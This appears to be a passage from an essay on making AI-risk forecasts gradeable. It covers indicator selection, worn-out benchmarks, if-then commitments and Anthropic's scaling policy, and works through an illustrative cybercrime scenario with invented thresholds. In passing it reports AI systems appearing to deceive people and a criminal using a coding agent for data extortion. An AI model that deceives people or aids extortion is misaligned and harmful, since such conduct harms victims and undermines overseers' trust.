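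McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Judged by the superforecasters' answers, nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. But even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

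For 2030, the superforecasters and the experts both gave the top rank to a question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life. The answer would be "yes" if any of five events happened, such as AI keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Counting any of the five makes the indicator much less likely to miss the danger because of one wrong detail. On average, a "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by about 13 and the experts' by about two.

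These rankings are shaky, partly because one person's strong opinion helped put that question at the top. The researchers had also added two questions at random from the bottom half of the quick ranking, and the experts ranked one of them second among the 2030 questions. So the quick ranking probably eliminated some good indicators. Nobody yet knows whether people will change their minds as much as they predicted.

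The method is still useful on a small scale. A writer can ask a few people, including at least one sceptic, which developments in the next two years would change their estimate and how likely they think those developments are. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics would respond most to lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI, while people already worried about AI would respond most to news about alignment. Indicators chosen by one side may therefore not change the other side's estimates.

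### Questions that resolve soon and questions that matter

Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the conditional trees, has described a tension between rigour and relevance. Forecasts about next year's events can be graded clearly, but those events may have little to do with a catastrophe decades away. Forecasters can also ask about the catastrophe directly, but by the time anyone knows the answer it may be too late to act. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) compares two possible warnings of nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would be a terrible sign but is very unlikely. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would barely change the long-run risk. The best indicators are more likely than the attack and tell forecasters more about the long-run risk than the skirmishes.

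One solution is to use several short-term indicators that are each related to the long-term outcome but not closely related to one another. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10%, and each of three indicators is twice as likely to appear if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. If all three appear, the chance rises to 47% if they are otherwise independent, but only to 18% if they all measure the same thing. Three coding benchmarks may therefore provide little more evidence than one, while a benchmark, a loss figure and a count of attackers could provide much more.

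Karger and colleagues also propose asking forecasters to predict what another team of good forecasters will say about the distant question. This provides feedback within days. But it rewards agreement, and both teams could make the same mistake, so it can't replace an indicator that depends on events.

### Indicators that wear out

An indicator can stop being informative before its date arrives. In an example from Karger and colleagues, one indicator was whether AI would score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030, which they gave an illustrative 50% chance. AI now often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person hours, so people would probably learn little about which future they are in from a pass on short programming problems.

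SWE-bench Verified, one of the AI Futures Project's indicators for 2025, became unreliable for a different reason. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Memorization could therefore raise a model's score, and faulty tests could lower it. The same problem affects risk models that use benchmarks as inputs.

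Safety tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it could run. The company could argue that a model that failed such tests wasn't dangerous, but passing didn't prove that a model was dangerous, because knowing the answers is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies end, there are more powerful models.

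A writer should decide in advance when to retire an indicator and what will replace it. For a benchmark, the rule might be to switch to a named harder test once the best score passes 90%, and to keep publishing the old result. An indicator can't fairly test a claim if the writer replaces it only after an unwelcome result.

Indicators also become less reliable when people have a reason to influence them. If a company promises to reach a certain security standard, its staff may do whatever satisfies the wording and neglect less visible work that would improve security more. Using several measures makes it harder to satisfy them all without improving security, especially if an outsider collects at least one of them.

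### If-then commitments

An indicator is most useful when somebody has promised to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of AI companies' safety frameworks. If a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, the developer must add a set of agreed safeguards. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that these commitments establish who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when. People who expect a danger in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050 can therefore agree to the same commitment.

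The date can stay open, but the trigger and the response need a lot of detail. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of AI that can advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. Its notes describe an attacker with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The trigger is a model that would give this attacker a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%. In response, the developer must reliably keep such advice from determined users and make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the model. If the developer can't do both, it shouldn't deploy or even store the model. Because tests can miss an ability, the response can begin when the model seems close to the trigger.

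Vague triggers, like those in several companies' hacking thresholds, are hard to grade later. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggested pairing each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For the weapons example, an AI might have to guide an amateur through the whole of an equally difficult but safe task.

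Anthropic's experience shows the problem with vague triggers. The company found its preset levels of ability "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In May 2025 it switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. That was a sensible precaution, but Anthropic lacked good evidence that the risk was high, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

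A highly disruptive response can also distort judgement about whether its trigger has been met. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic, described this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the company's safety policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements.

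In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause and began publishing nonbinding goals and grading itself on them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund thought this was better than retaining a promise the company wouldn't keep, but noted that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has the same main parts. A commitment is more credible if the person who decides whether its trigger has been met doesn't bear the burden of the response.

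Adding a number to a trigger helps only if the measurement method is also fixed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration quite precise but criticized the company for not saying how it would measure acceleration. METR's later estimates varied so much with the method of analysis that people could use the same data to argue either that Anthropic had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't.

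A trigger can also be too narrow. Jackson and colleagues criticise companies' hacking thresholds for often relying only on ability tests or narrow scenarios. They describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand up to $500,000. A commitment that applied only when AI found new kinds of software flaw might have missed this case. As with the election example, it would be safer to list several triggers, any one of which is enough.

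*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI has already done, or nearly done, things, such as appearing to deceive people, that would have justified a pause if someone had written a commitment in 2020. This is a fair warning that people can get used to behaviour that once alarmed them. But it is easy to choose triggers after learning which ones would have been met, and the post admits that the right response is unknown. A dated commitment avoids both problems by stating the trigger and the response in advance.

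The Carnegie Endowment paper notes that if-then commitments work best for a small number of separate, preventable catastrophes, and less well for harm that builds up through many small incidents. Most cybercrime does harm in this gradual way, so its indicators should usually trigger modest changes that an agency can reverse.

### Level 2, rewritten

Level 2 of the cybercrime claim was that by 2030 AI would make cybercrime considerably worse by lowering the skill an attack needs, so that more groups attack. Here is a version that someone could grade, with probabilities and thresholds invented for illustration.

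The coarse claim is that the FBI's annual report on 2029 will give total reported losses of at least $30 billion, including at least $3 billion from complaints labelled as AI-related. The probability is 80% if no large new national protection programme starts before the end of 2029, and 65% if one does.

If the coarse claim is true, there is a 70% chance that the **mechanism** is AI letting many people carry out attacks they lack the skill to do alone. For this claim to be graded correct, two things must be true at the end of 2029. A named security company's list of active extortion groups must be at least 50% longer than at the end of 2025. In a random sample of 50 groups new to the list, at least 20 must have used AI for a step their members couldn't have done themselves.

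The essential detail is that newcomers carry out the extra attacks, because this determines which organisations most need protection. Their use of coding agents and their ransom demands for stolen data are illustrative.

| Indicator and source | Date | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related losses for 2027, from the FBI | Mid-2028 | $1.6 billion | The national cyber agency starts a protection programme |
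| Beginners attacking practice networks, in a government test | End of 2027 | At least 30% succeed with AI, and under 10% without | AI companies tighten checks on hacking requests |
| Extortion groups, from the same company's list | End of 2027 | 20% more than in 2025 | The agency moves money from likely targets to small organisations |

The coarse claim is false if either loss figure falls short. The mechanism is false if either of its two tests fails, even if AI helped criminals in some other way. The whole claim is void if the FBI stops labelling AI-related complaints, but only the mechanism is void if the security company changes how it counts groups.

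The writer names one grader, a sceptic names the other, and a third person settles disagreements. Neither the graders nor the third person works for the agency or an AI company.

The rewritten version is much longer and narrower than the original sentence. It ignores unreported losses, and a list of extortion groups leaves out many fraudsters. The $30 billion threshold requires total losses to grow by about 9% a year from 2025, well below the recent rate, while AI-related losses must grow by about 35% a year. A writer who thinks "considerably worse" means more than this should raise the thresholds and lower the probability. The chance of both layers coming true is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, about the same as the 55% that the invented forecaster gave level 2 earlier.

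### Two imagined outcomes

In the first outcome, the FBI reports losses of $44 billion for 2029, including $7 billion related to AI, and no new protection programme has begun. The list of extortion groups has grown by only 15%, and eight of the 50 new groups relied on AI for work they lacked the skill to do themselves. Established groups used AI to attack more victims.

The coarse claim is true and scores −0.32. The claim about the mechanism is false and scores log₂(0.3), or −1.74, for a total of −2.06. A rival who gave each layer 50% would score −1 on each. Neither the total nor an all-or-nothing "miss" would show that the writer did better than the rival on the danger and worse on its cause. The third indicator could also have prevented a costly mistake. If the list had grown by less than 20% by the end of 2027, the agency would not have moved its money to small organisations.

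In the second outcome, all three indicators pass their thresholds. The agency starts a large protection programme in 2028, and the FBI reports losses of $27 billion for 2029, including $2.4 billion related to AI. The list of groups is 60% longer, and 25 of the 50 new groups depended on AI.

The coarse claim is false. A programme began, so the 65% forecast applies, and it scores log₂(0.35), or −1.51. Newcomers did arrive as described, but the graders don't score the mechanism because the rise in losses it was meant to explain didn't happen. A writer who wants credit for the mechanism in this case has to give it a separate probability, conditional on the coarse claim being false.

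This would also count as a miss under all-or-nothing grading, even though the warning may have helped keep losses down, which is the purpose of a threat model. The result can't prove that the warning helped, since losses might have stayed low without the programme. Comparing organisations that joined the programme early with similar ones that joined late would give better evidence than the national total.

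### A checklist for someone else's scenario

1. Which statements does the writer present as predictions, and which are only illustrations?
2. What would make the coarse claim false? If nothing could, its probability means very little.
3. Does the mechanism have its own probability, given that the coarse claim is true?
4. Which detail would change the reader's decision if it were false, and how does the writer know it?
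5. How much probability has the writer left for other routes to the same outcome?
6. Will at least one indicator give a result before the reader has to act?
7. Has any indicator already happened or worn out, and is there a rule for replacing it?
8. Would a sceptic change their mind if the indicator appeared?
9. Who collects the data, and do they gain from a particular result?
10. If an indicator passes its threshold, who will do what, and how long will it take?
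11. Who grades the scenario, and did the writer agree to the rules before knowing the outcome?
12. Can readers still see earlier versions, including predictions that the writer has since dropped?
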